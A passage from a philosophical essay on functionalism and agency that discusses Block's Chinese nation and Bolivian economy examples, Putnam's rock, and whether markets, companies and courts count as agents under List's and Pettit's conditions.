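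Another of Block's examples is harder for List's conditions: a computer that imitates you by calculating the path of every particle in your body. Block thinks it would not be intelligent, because it would only be calculating particle paths. But unlike the look-up table, the calculation would include counterparts of your beliefs and desires, which would affect one another much as yours do. This gives a functionalist a good reason to treat the two machines differently.

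### Systems that store some of their behaviour

A requirement that excluded everything with stored responses would exclude people, who memorise multiplication tables and telephone numbers. The hard part is saying how much a system can store and still be an agent.

Block describes a man called Jones who seems to be a genius when he plays chess against two grandmasters at once, but he is copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson note that anyone with a complete enough table of expert moves could play good chess without having any skill at it. If the rules changed, the table might become useless, unless it also included moves for the new rules.

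Many chess programs play their opening moves from a stored list and start calculating when the opponent does something not on it. We can reasonably say that such a program is trying to win from its first move, because the stored moves are only a shortcut and the program can work out a move when they run out. We would have much less reason to say this of a program that stopped at the end of its list, even if it had played the same opening.

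The amount of stored behaviour therefore matters less than what the system does when that behaviour fails. If a kitchen robot has a fixed grip for spoons but tries another when the spoon slips, the stored grip serves the robot's goal. Block suggests that a more practical conversation machine might combine some stored conversations with the tricks of an early program by Joseph Weizenbaum, which looked for words such as "father" and gave a stock reply. The machine could fall back on these tricks, but it could not use them to detect or correct a mistake in the stored conversations, so adding them would not make it an agent.

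### The economy of Bolivia

The economy in *Troubles with Functionalism* has nearly the opposite fault to a look-up machine. Its inner states affect one another in the right way, but they have the wrong connections to the world.

Block introduces the relevant kind of functionalism with a toy theory. Skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. A functionalist can remove the mental words and say that there are states X and Y such that skin damage causes X, X causes Y and a cry of "ouch", and Y causes a wrinkled brow. To be in pain is to be in state X. If T is the theory, we can write this as

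∃X ∃Y T(X, Y, skin damage, "ouch", wrinkled brow)

where ∃ means "there is". This description still mentions skin and brows, so it excludes creatures that have neither. One way to include them is to treat inputs and outputs in the same way as inner states:

∃X ∃Y ∃I ∃O₁ ∃O₂ T(X, Y, I, O₁, O₂)

Any input and any two outputs now qualify, as long as the causes and effects form the same pattern. Suppose a fall in the price of tin shrinks Bolivia's currency reserves. The shrinking reserves delay a debt payment and raise interest rates, and the higher rates reduce imports. On this version of the toy theory, the shrinking reserves are pain and the high interest rates are worry.

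A real theory of the mind would be far more complicated, so no economy would match it by accident. Block therefore imagines that a wealthy sheikh takes control of Bolivia's economy and arranges its finances to match the pattern of his own mind. He can use unfamiliar quantities, so one of his mental states might correspond to the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. If inputs and outputs are just whatever goes in and comes out, functionalism implies that the economy has the same mental states as the sheikh. *Troubles with Functionalism* takes it as given that the economy of Bolivia could not have mental states, however much "powerful hobbyists" distort it.

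There is a better reason to reject this result than the one a functionalist might suspect, which is prejudice against minds made of money. Suppose the sheikh believes there is tea in his kitchen, and a certain rate of inflation corresponds to this belief. The inflation rate has no connection with the kitchen and would stay the same if someone drank all the tea. The economy reproduces how the belief affects the sheikh's other states, but not what makes it a belief about tea.

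### The dilemma about inputs and outputs

One remedy is to describe inputs and outputs more specifically, but descriptions in terms of limbs or nerve impulses are chauvinist. Block also argues against the possibility of a better physical description.

Someone badly burned in a fire might be able to communicate only through the electrical activity of their brain. An exciting thought produces a pattern that listeners read as a dot in Morse code, and a dull thought produces a dash. The listeners reply by stimulating the brain directly. The person's brain is then part of their input and output devices. If thoughts are multiply realisable, as functionalists say, no single physical description can cover all possible inputs and outputs, because these may include the states that realise thoughts.

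Functionalists cannot avoid this problem by describing outputs as actions, such as punching someone who has been offensive, because they want to explain the mind without using mental terms. Block does not regard this as a conclusive refutation, but he thinks functionalists must show how a satisfactory description is possible.

List's conditions require an agent to represent its environment and act on it, which suggests identifying inputs and outputs by their relations to things outside the agent. For example, an input is whatever makes a state vary with the position of the spoon, and an output is whatever moves the spoon. This description uses no mental terms and does not require eyes, limbs or nerves, so it includes the burned patient, whose brain activity varies with what people say and can get them to open a window. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson defend a similar view. They deny that a system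 has a mental life like ours if it only shuffles inputs and outputs that have no natural connection to what our thoughts are about.

This partly meets Block's challenge. It is still hard to say which connections count, since an inner state may vary with the spoon, the light the spoon reflects and the activity of the robot's camera. But this is a general problem about representation that also arises for animals and people.

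### Can a wall run a program?

Hilary Putnam and John Searle made the stronger claim that almost every object already realises almost every program, so no sheikh is necessary. Putnam, who had helped found functionalism, argued for this in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. We can illustrate his argument with a machine table that only alternates between states A and B, and a rock that we watch for four minutes. Putnam assumes that the rock's exact physical condition never repeats, so we can match its conditions with the states as follows.

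| Minute | Condition of the rock | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p₁ | A |
| 2 | p₂ | B |
| 3 | p₃ | A |
| 4 | p₄ | B |

We then define A as "p₁ or p₃" and B as "p₂ or p₄". The rock alternates between A and B, as the program requires, and each condition causes the next. Searle similarly said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in its molecules' movement matched the program's structure.

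Putnam concluded that anything with the right inputs and outputs realises a program that has inputs and outputs. If he is right, functionalism is no better than behaviourism, and the look-up machine has whatever inner states we choose to attribute to it.

The simplest reply also applied to the bucket of water. A program determines what would have happened in other circumstances too, but our definitions cover only what the rock actually did. If someone had warmed the rock during the second minute, it would probably have entered a condition that is neither A nor B.

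This reply may not be enough. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), David Chalmers argued that an object with a reliable clock and a dial could meet this requirement for any simple program without inputs, if the mapping were contrived enough. He therefore also required the object to have the right causal structure. A word processor stores the text separately from the cursor's position, so the cursor can move while the text stays the same. To run WordStar, a wall would need separate parts that played these roles and affected one another in the right way.

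Philosophers have also objected to the mapping itself. The conditions p₁ and p₃ have nothing in common except that we needed both for A, and we could choose them only once we knew what the rock had done. A defender of multiple realisability cannot reject every grouping of different physical conditions, because a computer uses a range of voltages to represent a 1. But all those voltages have the same effect on the next part of the circuit, which is a good reason to group them.

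These replies rule out the rock and the wall, but not Block's economy. The sheikh has built a real causal structure, with separate parts that would respond correctly to inputs they never receive. A rule against strange quantities would not help much either, because he might be able to build the structure using ordinary prices and interest rates.

List's conditions exclude the wall more directly. If someone moves the tea, the wall does nothing different. Even if some minute difference in its molecules varied with the tea's position, that difference would not guide the wall to do anything about the tea. Crediting the wall with a desire to stay where it is, as Dennett's lectern supposedly has, would not make it meet the conditions, because nothing in the wall would make it go back if someone moved it.

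The economy as Block describes it also fails, because its states do not track what the sheikh's beliefs are about. But suppose the sheikh improves it. When the tea in his kitchen runs low, a sensor triggers a purchase of bonds. The bond price affects the rest of the economy, and a certain combination of prices leads to an order for more tea. If the usual supplier closes, the same prices lead to an order from another supplier. Other prices set the target amount of tea, and changing them changes the orders.

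If the sheikh has to adjust the prices at every step, he is the agent and the economy is his puppet. If he retires and the arrangement keeps the kitchen supplied without him, it seems to meet List's conditions, at least with respect to tea. Block would presumably still find it absurd to say that the economy wanted anything. But his original example was absurd largely because the economy had no connection to what its states were supposed to be about, and in this version it has one.

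## A nation acting as a brain

Block's Bolivian economy copies the pattern of one man's mind but has no connection with what his thoughts were about. In a better-known example from the same article, the copy has a body with eyes, ears and hands, and a whole population does the work of its brain. This example is harder to dismiss than the economy because the body can find things and pick them up.

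### Little men and a billion radios

*Troubles with Functionalism* starts with a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head. The nerves from its sense organs lead to a bank of lights inside the head, and a set of buttons controls the nerves to its muscles. A card on the wall shows a single letter. The head is full of little men, each with one simple task. One of them acts only when the card reads G and light 17 comes on. He then presses button 191 and changes the card to M.

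Each man carries out one entry in a machine table. Four such men could run Block's Coke machine, one for each combination of its two states and two coins. The men in the hollow head follow a table that describes you, so the body behaves as you would, though none of them needs to understand why.

Block then replaces the little men with the people of China, chosen because it had a billion inhabitants. The government, persuaded of functionalism, agrees to realise a human mind for an hour. Each citizen gets a two-way radio and the task of one little man. Satellites display the current letter to the whole country, and radio links the people to the artificial body. In many retellings, each citizen imitates a single neuron instead. Block considers something like that only in a note, and the difference matters for agency.

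The idea of making a thinker out of people is older than Block's article. In "The Game", a 1961 story by the Soviet physicist and science fiction writer Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematicians sit in a stadium and pass numbers to one another according to rules. They learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese, a language none of them knows. In 1974 Lawrence Davis imagined a giant robot whose pain system consisted of telephone lines and offices full of staff, and asked whether the robot would be in pain. Block's example raises both the issue of understanding, as in Dneprov's story, and the issue of feeling, as in Davis's example, which is partly why it is hard to say what it shows.

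### The absent qualia argument

Block says there is at least an initial doubt about whether the system has any mental states, and especially about whether it feels anything. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the way a headache hurts, "qualia". The argument runs as follows:

- According to machine functionalism, having a certain felt state, Q, is the same thing as being in a certain state of the table, S.
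- The system made of people can be in S.
- It is doubtful that this system feels anything, so it is doubtful that it is in Q.
- It is therefore doubtful that Q and S are the same.

If Q and S were the same state, any system in S would also be in Q, so a single system in S but not in Q would refute the theory. The argument therefore depends on the doubt that the nation feels anything. Block admits that such intuitions are unreliable, since a lump of grey tissue seems no more likely to feel pain than a crowd of little men does. But we know from our own case that brains can feel, and we have no such knowledge about crowds.

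He adds that the system, unlike you, was designed to mimic someone. We can therefore explain its screams by its design, without supposing that it is in pain. This removes one argument for its having feelings, but it gives us little reason to think it has none. An artificial heart mimics a natural one, and it does pump blood. Functionalists and their critics disagree about whether pain is like pumping in this respect.

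Block then applies his principle about absurd consequences. He finds no independent reason to think the system has a mind, no way to explain away the absurdity, and no good argument for the version of functionalism based on common sense. He acknowledges that someone might still explain the absurdity away, so the argument is a challenge to functionalists rather than a refutation.

### Objections to the set-up

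One might object that nothing could be equivalent to you for only an hour, because your organisation includes how you would react to spending a week reading nothing but the *Reader's Digest*. Block replies that a machine table describes what a system would do if it received a given input in a given state. A computer that runs for a second still has its whole program during that second, and the population likewise has its whole machine table during its hour.

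Another objection is that if the Yangtze flooded, the citizens might abandon their radios and the body would collapse, though nothing comparable could happen to you. Block answers that whoever describes a system has to say which signals count as its inputs, and he counts only the nerve signals in the artificial body. A flood is therefore a malfunction, like a bomb going off inside a computer.

The system might also be too slow to hold a conversation or play bridge. Block asks us to imagine creatures that seem almost lifeless until time-lapse films show them talking. They say that they can make sense of us only by watching greatly slowed-down films of us. It would be strange to deny them minds because they are slow. Even if speed did matter, a faster system is possible in principle, and Block needs only that possibility.

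Another objection is to ask what you would say if X-rays showed that your own head was full of trained fleas, each carrying out one entry in a table. Block replies that if you could not be certain you had feelings regardless of what was in your head, you should start to doubt that you had them. If you could be certain, then at least one flea-filled head has feelings, but supposing this assumes the very thing he doubts, like asking an atheist what he would say if he turned out to be God. The reply is logically sound, but hardly anyone who saw such an X-ray would conclude that they had never been in pain. This suggests that our doubts about the little men depend a good deal on looking at them from outside.

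Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked the numbers. According to Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, they calculated that the system would need at least 10^30,000,000 people to represent the complexity of a mind. It is easy to see how figures of this size arise. A table needs an entry for every possible input in every state, and thirty nerves that are each either on or off already allow

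2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824

inputs. A billion people could not cover even one state of a creature with thirty such nerves. A hundred million on-off cells, roughly the number of light-sensitive cells in one eye, allow about 10^30,000,000 patterns.

Block's argument requires only that the system be possible, so the calculation does not refute it, but it does weaken the intuition behind it. We feel confident that a billion people with radios would not jointly feel a headache, but a billion people could not implement the table. Nobody can picture a population large enough to do so, and it is unclear why we should trust our intuitions about one.

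### Putnam's rule and the particle people

Putnam's rule against minds made of minds seems designed for this case, but it is hard to formulate. If it excludes only things that divide entirely into parts that could each feel pain, it does not cover the Chinese system, whose artificial body cannot feel anything by itself. If it excludes anything with even one such part, it also excludes pregnant women and people with sentient parasites. Block therefore turns to a narrower version, which excludes things whose sentient parts play a crucial role, and offers as a counterexample a traveller made of tiny crewed spaceships.

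One could reword the rule to permit the crews and forbid the little men. Block calls this ad hoc and expects further counterexamples, perhaps including ordinary people. When surgeons treat epilepsy by cutting the nerves that connect the two halves of a patient's brain, each half then seems to be organised like a sentient being. If each half of an ordinary brain is also organised this way, the rule might imply that only people who have lost one half can feel pain.

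The comparison with the particle people suggests that the little men seem mindless because of the level at which they work. The amount of thinking in the head does not explain it, since the traveller's body contains far more. The spaceships leave the traveller's synapses and reasoning as they were, so no psychologist or neurologist could detect the change. The little men reproduce your behaviour by following a table, and need not have anything like your memory or your way of drawing conclusions. Block suggests that our intuitions partly reflect the reasonable view that a mind like ours depends on a psychology or a nervous system like ours. When he imagines a billion little men who each simulate one neuron, he says intuition "seems to founder".

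Defenders of group agency could not adopt a similar rule that no agent can be made up of other agents, because it would exclude every company and court along with the system run by the Chinese population.

### Does the system meet the three conditions?

Suppose the artificial body is standing in your kitchen at a time when you would want tea. It goes to the cupboard where you keep the tea, or to a shelf if it has seen someone move the tea there. The marionette steered from Mars would do the same, so we can't tell from this behaviour alone whether the system is an agent. We have to look at the states that produce the behaviour.

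In Block's original version, the only record the system keeps from one moment to the next is the letter on the satellites. That letter has to stand for your entire mental state, including where you think the tea is and whether you want any. If you changed your mind only about where the tea was, the satellites would display a different letter and a different group of citizens would be on call. Nothing in the system would correspond to your unchanged desire for tea.

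The robot controlled by a table of camera images had the same defect. One could group all the letters under which you want tea and call the group a desire, but different citizens respond to each letter and nothing in the system connects their responses, so it is doubtful that the original version meets List's conditions. Someone who thinks it absurd to call this version an agent may be right, but because its responses are unconnected, not because it is made of people.

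In the version where people imitate neurons, by contrast, the system meets the three conditions if you do. If some pattern of activity in your brain tracks where the tea is, a matching pattern of radio messages tracks it too, and affects where the body walks, where it looks and what it says when asked about the tea. Another pattern corresponds to your wanting tea, and either pattern can change without the other.

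Block describes a third arrangement, in which little men carry out the basic operations that scientific psychology attributes to us. One man takes items from a list and another checks whether they match something already stored. Block says that if psychologists discover that remembering something consists in storing a sentence-like object that expresses it, we may have reason to regard the system as remembering something once a man has put the right object in storage. A man could then replace a stored sentence about the cupboard with one about the shelf without changing the desire for tea. This system also seems to meet the conditions.

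The same two versions also do better on Pettit's internal robustness. The original system stops if the citizen responsible for the current letter and input has fallen asleep. A system that imitates a brain cell by cell can keep working after losing a few people, much as a brain can after losing a few cells. It also copes with change as well as you do, because it does whatever you would do in a new situation.

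The system would not count as an agent if agency also depended on its history or on how it keeps itself going, because it learned nothing for itself and the citizens do not depend on its finding food. But the same objections would apply to a perfect flesh-and-blood copy of you in its first hour, which most people would probably regard as an agent.

### Beliefs and wants without feeling

Block is willing to attribute beliefs, though not feelings, to a system that copies our psychology in detail. He argues that any psychological theory true of us would also be true of the copy, and asks what better reason there could be to attribute to it the states that psychology explains.

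He supports the distinction with a thought experiment about colour. Suppose someone puts lenses that swap red and green into the eyes of one of two identical twins at birth. At 21 the twins use colour words in the same way and are functionally equivalent, but perhaps grass looks to one as fire engines look to the other. Beliefs do not seem able to differ in this way. If one person thinks the tea is in the cupboard and not on the shelf, and another thinks the reverse, they will behave differently in some circumstances, so it is hard to see how they could be functionally equivalent. This is a good reason to expect a functional account to work better for agency than for experience.

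The concession covers only copies that share our detailed psychology, not those that match us just in the rough way that common sense describes. Block says that if our only reason for thinking something has a mind is that someone built it to match us in this rough way, differences in its inner processing are grounds for doubt. But we have reasons besides resemblance to you for treating the neuron-imitating system as an agent. It has states that track the tea and states that set the goal of drinking some, and these would be reasons to treat it as an agent even if it resembled nobody.

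The point about mimicry does not apply to agency either. A scream produced without pain only imitates a cry of pain, but if the body finds the tea after someone hides it, fills the kettle and brings you a cup, it has actually fetched tea. The body has states that guide it to the tea because its designers wanted to copy you, just as the kitchen robot has such states because an engineer planned them.

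A critic may object that the system would be badly wrong about its own sensations. If you have a headache, the system copying you will presumably believe that it has one too, and on Block's view there may be no headache. Block accepts this, because he thinks people can be mistaken about being in pain. He adds that if such mistakes are impossible, the functionalist is worse off, since the system would then lack the belief as well as the pain. Even then, the system would lack at most some beliefs about its own sensations, and it would still have its belief about where the tea is.

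Pain also has a motivational side, which may be separable from how it feels. Block cites frontal lobotomy patients, who typically report that they still have pains but are no longer bothered by them. They recognise a pinprick as sharp but often have little or no desire to avoid it. He suggests that an ordinary pain may combine a felt quality with a functional state. If so, the Chinese system could have the functional state, and pull the body's hand from a hot stove, without the felt quality. The functional state would be enough to meet List's conditions.

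Much of the absurdity therefore disappears once we set feeling aside. It still sounds odd to say that a billion people with radios want a cup of tea, but the oddness has a fairly simple explanation.

### The whole and its billion members

The sentence wrongly suggests that the citizens want the tea. A woman in Chengdu sends a signal because she is following instructions. She wants to do her job properly and perhaps go home early, and she may never have heard of your kitchen. Possibly no citizen wants the body to have tea. Every citizen could also be hungry while the system was not.

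Each citizen is an agent and acts intentionally when sending a signal. If the system is an agent, it is an additional one, with its own goals and sources of information. It learns about the kitchen through the body's eyes, while the woman in Chengdu learns about her radio through her own. The system could want tea even if no citizen does. You can likewise want tea though none of your neurons does, but this seems less strange because nobody expects a neuron to want anything.

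The system is also distinct from the Chinese state, since the government may want higher exports while the body wants tea. Block points out that the people and the body together might satisfy several machine tables, depending on which signals we count as inputs. He adds that one thing might have two very different functional descriptions, each good enough to justify attributing beliefs, in which case functionalists might have to attribute two separate sets of beliefs to it. A realist about agency can accept this if both sets of states really exist. The same people would then be part of two agents at once, as someone can sit on two committees.

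Because the members have minds of their own, they could also take over. Block allows that the little men might get bored and rearrange their work to gain some leisure, which does no harm as long as the work still gets done. But suppose some citizens agree to send signals that make the body rob a shop. The states copied from you would no longer control it, and it would be their puppet. The system remains a separate agent only while its members leave the body's aims alone. (In companies, by contrast, the members usually know what the organisation is trying to do and help to decide it.)

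### Accepting that the nation feels

Some functionalists, including Dennett, accept the whole verdict, including that the nation would have feelings. David Chalmers, who is not a reductive functionalist, argues for a similar conclusion. *Debating Functionalism (Block, Chalmers) (Part One)*, a podcast episode by Linsenmayer, Alwan and colleagues, states the central question of his argument: if Block is right, what would a creature halfway between you and the copy experience?

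Suppose surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with people who do the same jobs by radio. You go on saying that the tomato in front of you is bright red. If the final system feels nothing, either your experience vanished when one particular neuron was replaced, which seems arbitrary, or it faded gradually. If it faded, at some stage you saw only a dull pink but sincerely insisted that the tomato was bright red, although you were thinking clearly. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes your experience would not change.

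Block could accept fading, since he already allows that people can be wrong about what they feel, so the argument is less decisive about feeling than it first appears. But the argument also depends on the halfway creature still having beliefs about the tomato and being able to reach for it. If the creature had no beliefs, it could not be mistaken about its experience, and the case would not be implausible. The two sides therefore share the same starting assumption about agency.

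### Block's biological view

Another way to resist the example is to require that the right kind of mechanism carry out the functional roles. Mary's Room's *China brain* describes a version of this reply based on work by the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who ties the functional roles of mental states to the physical mechanisms that carry them out in the brain. A nation passing radio messages would not necessarily contain such a mechanism, so this kind of functionalist need not call it conscious.

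Block suggested in 1978 that felt qualities might depend on the physical or chemical nature of our information processing, and he develops the suggestion in a recent paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* As Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) explain in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, he distinguishes a functional role from its realiser, the mechanism that fills it. His "meat hypothesis" is that consciousness depends on our biological realisers as well as on the roles. Sophisticated computers are good candidates for consciousness if roles are what matter, but simple animals with nerve cells like ours may be better candidates if realisers matter.

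One of Block's arguments comes from evolution. Comb jellies may have been the first animals to branch off from the rest, and at least one kind has an almost entirely electrical nervous system at one stage of its life. In most other animals with nervous systems, signals travel electrically within cells but usually pass between them chemically. Only this electrochemical arrangement has led to animals that are strong candidates for consciousness. Block calls the idea speculative, and necessarily so, because it compares two branches of the animal kingdom that differ in many other ways. Comb jellies have also survived for more than 500 million years, so their nervous system has failed only in that it did not lead to more complex animals.

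In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block says he cares about mechanisms rather than materials. Neurons might work with different ions, for example, as long as the mechanism was similar. He contrasts this with Seth's position in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, which he takes to be that the material itself matters. His verdict on the traveller made of tiny spaceships already fits this distinction, since only the traveller's matter is new. He gives the biological hypothesis and its computational rival a probability of 50 per cent each.

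Allowing different ions makes the hypothesis less chauvinist but also makes it look more like functionalism, because releasing a chemical into a gap so that channels open in the next cell is itself a role that different substances could fill. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) reports that Block recognises this problem and that he replies that if we keep going to lower levels, we eventually reach something that is not computational. He may be right, but we would still not know at which level the details stop mattering for consciousness.

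Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, argue that no experiment could support the strongest form of the hypothesis, that biology matters in itself. Suppose doctors replace part of a patient's brain with a chip that processes information in exactly the same way. The patient still reports being conscious and passes every test. Someone who holds the strong view must accept that the patient's experience may have changed or disappeared, but no observation could confirm it. Experiments can test the weaker claim that biology matters because it makes special kinds of information processing possible, but that claim is compatible with functionalism, because the processing is what counts.

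This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to confirm the meat hypothesis in a laboratory. But the patient's reports don't confirm the functionalist's view either, because they would be the same whether or not the chip preserved experience. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) notes in discussing Block that introspection does not help. When you have a headache, the role and the biological realiser are both present, and you can't tell by attending to the headache which of them makes it hurt.

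The dispute matters less for agency. In the interview, Block compares consciousness with gravity and freezing. A computer can simulate a liquid freezing without anything freezing, and it may likewise be able to simulate consciousness without being conscious. He thinks reasoning is probably different, because there is a good case that a machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning really is reasoning. If that is right, a system of people with radios could work out where the tea is and act on the conclusion, even if only biological systems can feel thirst.

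A critic could still extend the biological requirement to beliefs and desires. This would exclude the Chinese system, but also every robot made of ordinary electronics and probably every company, since companies reach decisions through votes and memos rather than synapses. Block's reasons for taking the requirement seriously concern feeling, so the critic would need a separate argument that beliefs and desires also require biology.

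## Markets, companies and countries

Unlike the China brain, companies and countries exist, and social scientists explain their behavior by attributing desires and knowledge to them. List treats this as evidence that some of them really are agents. But people also attribute desires to crowds, generations and the bond market, and a good definition of agency should not count all of these as agents.

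### The indispensability argument

List argues for group agency from two premises:

1. We cannot make sense of how certain organised collectives behave without ascribing intentional agency to them.
2. If we cannot explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional justification for thinking that it really has that property.

It follows that we have a provisional justification for thinking that these collectives are agents.

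The first premise is partly a claim about what social scientists have found to work. List thinks a profit-maximising firm may fit economists' model of a self-interested maximiser better than any human does. Scholars have also modelled the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as two players in a game. The second premise comes from the view in philosophy of science that our best theories are our best guide to what exists. For example, we believe in electromagnetic fields because physicists need them to explain certain phenomena. This justification is provisional because theories change and there may be special reasons to doubt a particular one.

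The argument applies only where the first premise holds. People who happen to be on a street together do not qualify as an agent, since treating them as one would explain nothing. Workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good do not qualify either, although they act together and may share intentions. List compares such cases to two people carrying a piano downstairs, where we need to know what each person intends but don't need to attribute further beliefs and goals to the pair. A group whose members disagree, such as a company whose directors quarrel about strategy, can still be an agent if we have to treat it as one to explain what it does.

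The argument requires that ascribing agency be indispensable, not just useful. Macroeconomists often model all the households in a country as a single household that plans its spending, but this is a simplification, and hardly anyone infers that the households form an agent. A defender of group agency has to show that treating a firm as an agent is more than this kind of simplification.

For a realist, explanatory usefulness is only evidence of agency, so something could fail the test and still be an agent. List says that a thermostat might qualify in a very basic sense, though we gain little by viewing it this way. To find out whether a market or a crowd has the relevant states, we have to look at how it works.

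### The bond market

Suppose a government announces a large tax cut without saying how it will pay for it. Investors start to think inflation or default is more likely, and the price of the government's bonds falls until there are again as many buyers as sellers. The price varies with the government's prospects and guides what thousands of people do, so it looks like a representational state. The market also restores balance after a disturbance, as a thermostat does.

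Pettit's requirements of robustness do not exclude the market. It adjusts to wars, elections and bad harvests, and it would carry on if new people gradually replaced every trader, whereas many companies would cope less well with losing their founder. The market also can't be excluded on the grounds that no trader is trying to restore the balance, because by functionalist criteria a system of people imitating a brain's neurons could be trying to get tea even if none of those people were.

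The market seems to lack a goal. Journalists sometimes write that the bond market wanted a government to abandon its budget and forced it to do so. But if the government had refused, bond prices would have settled at a lower level and the market would have done nothing further to change the government's mind. Some investors might have lobbied ministers, but then the investors would have been acting, not the market. By contrast, a company that wants a change in the law and fails to persuade one minister can approach another, pay for advertisements or go to court.

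List's third condition requires a capacity to act on an environment, so the market would not meet it even if, as a critic could argue, its goal were the balance between buyers and sellers. That balance is a relation among the market's own parts. Similarly, a human body keeps its temperature steady by sweating, and we do not usually regard sweating as something the person does. If a defender of the three conditions did accept this kind of regulation as action, the market would be an agent at about the same level as the thermostat.

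The indispensability argument also gives us no reason to count the market as an agent. Economists explain bond prices by what traders, funds and central banks believe and want. When a trader says that the market expects a cut in interest rates, we can restate this as a claim about prices without losing anything.

### Crowds, generations and boards of directors

Crowds are easier to rule out as agents. When people run to the same shelter in a storm, each is trying to keep dry, but the crowd has no mechanism for redirecting them if the shelter is full.

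A generation may differ from its parents in what most of its members believe and want, but these majorities are only totals, and nobody in the generation acts on them as such. Suppose the share of people in their twenties who want to live in a city falls from 51 per cent to 49. A few of them move elsewhere and the rest carry on as before. A board's decision, by contrast, guides the company's behaviour. If there are nine directors, one changed vote can turn a majority of five to four for a new factory into a majority against it. Hundreds of employees then do something different, including people who never heard about the vote.

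A company can also represent something its employees know to be false. If a flood ruins the kettles in a warehouse, everyone who works there may know it while the stock records still list the kettles as sound. The company will go on selling them until someone corrects the records. The table-top robot makes the same kind of mistake when it registers a fallen bottle as upright. The kettle case gives us a reason to distinguish the company's representation from anything in its employees' heads.

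### Dealing with a group as one deals with a person

Pettit suggests another way to tell companies from markets. In a second paper from 2014, *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, he distinguishes two kinds of evidence that something is an agent. We can watch how it interacts with its impersonal surroundings, as we watched the kitchen robot deal with spoons, or how it interacts with other persons. Both kinds may be relevant to an individual human. Pettit holds that only interpersonal evidence can establish a group's agency in practice, although that evidence may be indirect.

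A customer can complain to a company, get a promise from it and sue if the promise is broken. Nobody can do this with the bond market, because no one has the authority to speak for it. If a trader made a promise on its behalf, the other traders would have no reason to keep it. Pettit concludes that all the group agents we recognise can make contracts and commitments, as people can.

This makes more sense as an account of how we find out that a group is an agent than as a criterion of agency. If agents had to be able to make commitments, neither dogs nor Pettit's own robots would be agents. Reading it as an account of how we find out also fits the words "in practice".

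On that reading, a group could be an agent without passing the test. A gang of art thieves might plan together, divide the work and find another way in when a museum changes its locks, but keep everything they steal and never negotiate with anyone. Such a gang seems to meet the three conditions. Something can also pass the test without being an agent, as when a shell company makes contracts but its owner controls everything it does.

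Groups may need special evidence of agency because we can often explain a group's effects on its surroundings by what its members are separately trying to do, as we can with the bond market. This problem does not arise for a robot, because its wheels and gripper have no plans of their own. If a company keeps an inconvenient promise that its present managers never made, it is harder to explain this by the managers' separate aims. But evidence of this kind will mostly reveal groups that are persons in Pettit's sense, able to assess and correct their own attitudes. We could easily miss a group that was an agent only in the way the robot is.

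### Are a company's beliefs like ours?

Even if economists need to ascribe beliefs to firms, those beliefs might not be the same kind of state as human beliefs. Rupert (2019), in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, compares "belief" to "jade", a word people apply to two different minerals. Groups don't do many of the things people do, such as writing dating profiles or putting babies down for naps, so he thinks it would be no surprise if the states that produce a court's rulings differed in kind from those that produce human behavior.

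List's functionalism does not settle whether companies have beliefs, because that depends on how detailed the description of a belief's role is. In a human being, a belief interacts with hopes, fears, memories and perceptions. Cognitive scientists add much more, such as a circuit that may simulate each arm movement from a copy of the outgoing command, in time to correct the movement. Companies have beliefs if the role includes hardly any of this detail, but not if it includes even a modest amount. Rupert doubts that the thin similarity between companies and people in the first case explains anything. This is close to Block's choice between chauvinism and liberality.

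Rupert proposes a test for whether two things are of the same kind. Physicists can add terms for friction and an external force to the equation for an idealised pendulum, and so describe a wide range of other systems. Their success is good evidence that all of these systems are harmonic oscillators. If groups and people share a kind of cognition, scientists should be able to adjust a good model of one until it fits the other, and the parts the models have in common should help explain what both groups and people do. Models of rational choice already apply to people and firms, but Rupert regards these models as fragments that match human psychology only over a narrow range.

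He also observes that most groups do only a few kinds of things. The US Supreme Court issues decisions and a basketball team plays basketball, while a person can tell a joke, study for an exam and switch between tasks as needed. A group is also nearly always less flexible than its members, whereas a person is more flexible than any specialised part of their mind. These are good reasons to doubt that a court thinks as a human being does, but it could still be an agent, since the three conditions allow an agent to have a single goal.

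Rupert's appeal to parsimony is a more serious objection, because it challenges List's first premise. Suppose all the judges on an appeal court vote to uphold a conviction, though none believes the defendant is guilty. Each judge has a reason for voting that way, such as respect for precedent or fear of a riot. These reasons explain the ruling, so we don't need to add that the court itself believes the defendant is guilty. List and Pettit claim that we have "little chance" of keeping track of a group agent by thinking about its members. Rupert finds this puzzling, because their book describes how members' votes determine a group's position in enough detail that a lobbyist could use it to work out whom to persuade.

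He is right that the court's belief adds nothing to the explanation of a single ruling. And if the only problem were that so many individuals are hard to follow, better records would solve it. Dennett's answer to Nozick's Martians gives the defender a better reply. If the court would have followed the precedent whichever judges were sitting, an account of these judges' motives misses something about the court. Whether it would have is a question of fact, and the answer may well differ between courts.

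Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, draws on work by the psychologist Michael Tomasello to object to the idea of group agents. According to Tomasello, chimpanzees that hunt monkeys together coordinate their positions, but each is trying to get the meat for itself. Early humans learned to pursue a common goal, with each hunter knowing their own role and their partner's. If some members of a band want to hunt hares and others antelopes, and they cannot do both, a majority vote can produce a common intention. Spiegel holds that a group consists only of individuals synchronised in this way.

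Spiegel also holds that we should believe in whatever our best theories describe, which is close to List's second premise. The two disagree about whether the best theories include group agents. They may well agree about the hunting band, since it resembles List's cooperating villagers. The harder cases are organisations that keep pursuing a policy after everyone who voted for it has left. An account of how people's intentions combine explains how the policy began, but it may not explain why the policy continues.

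### Is the United States conscious?

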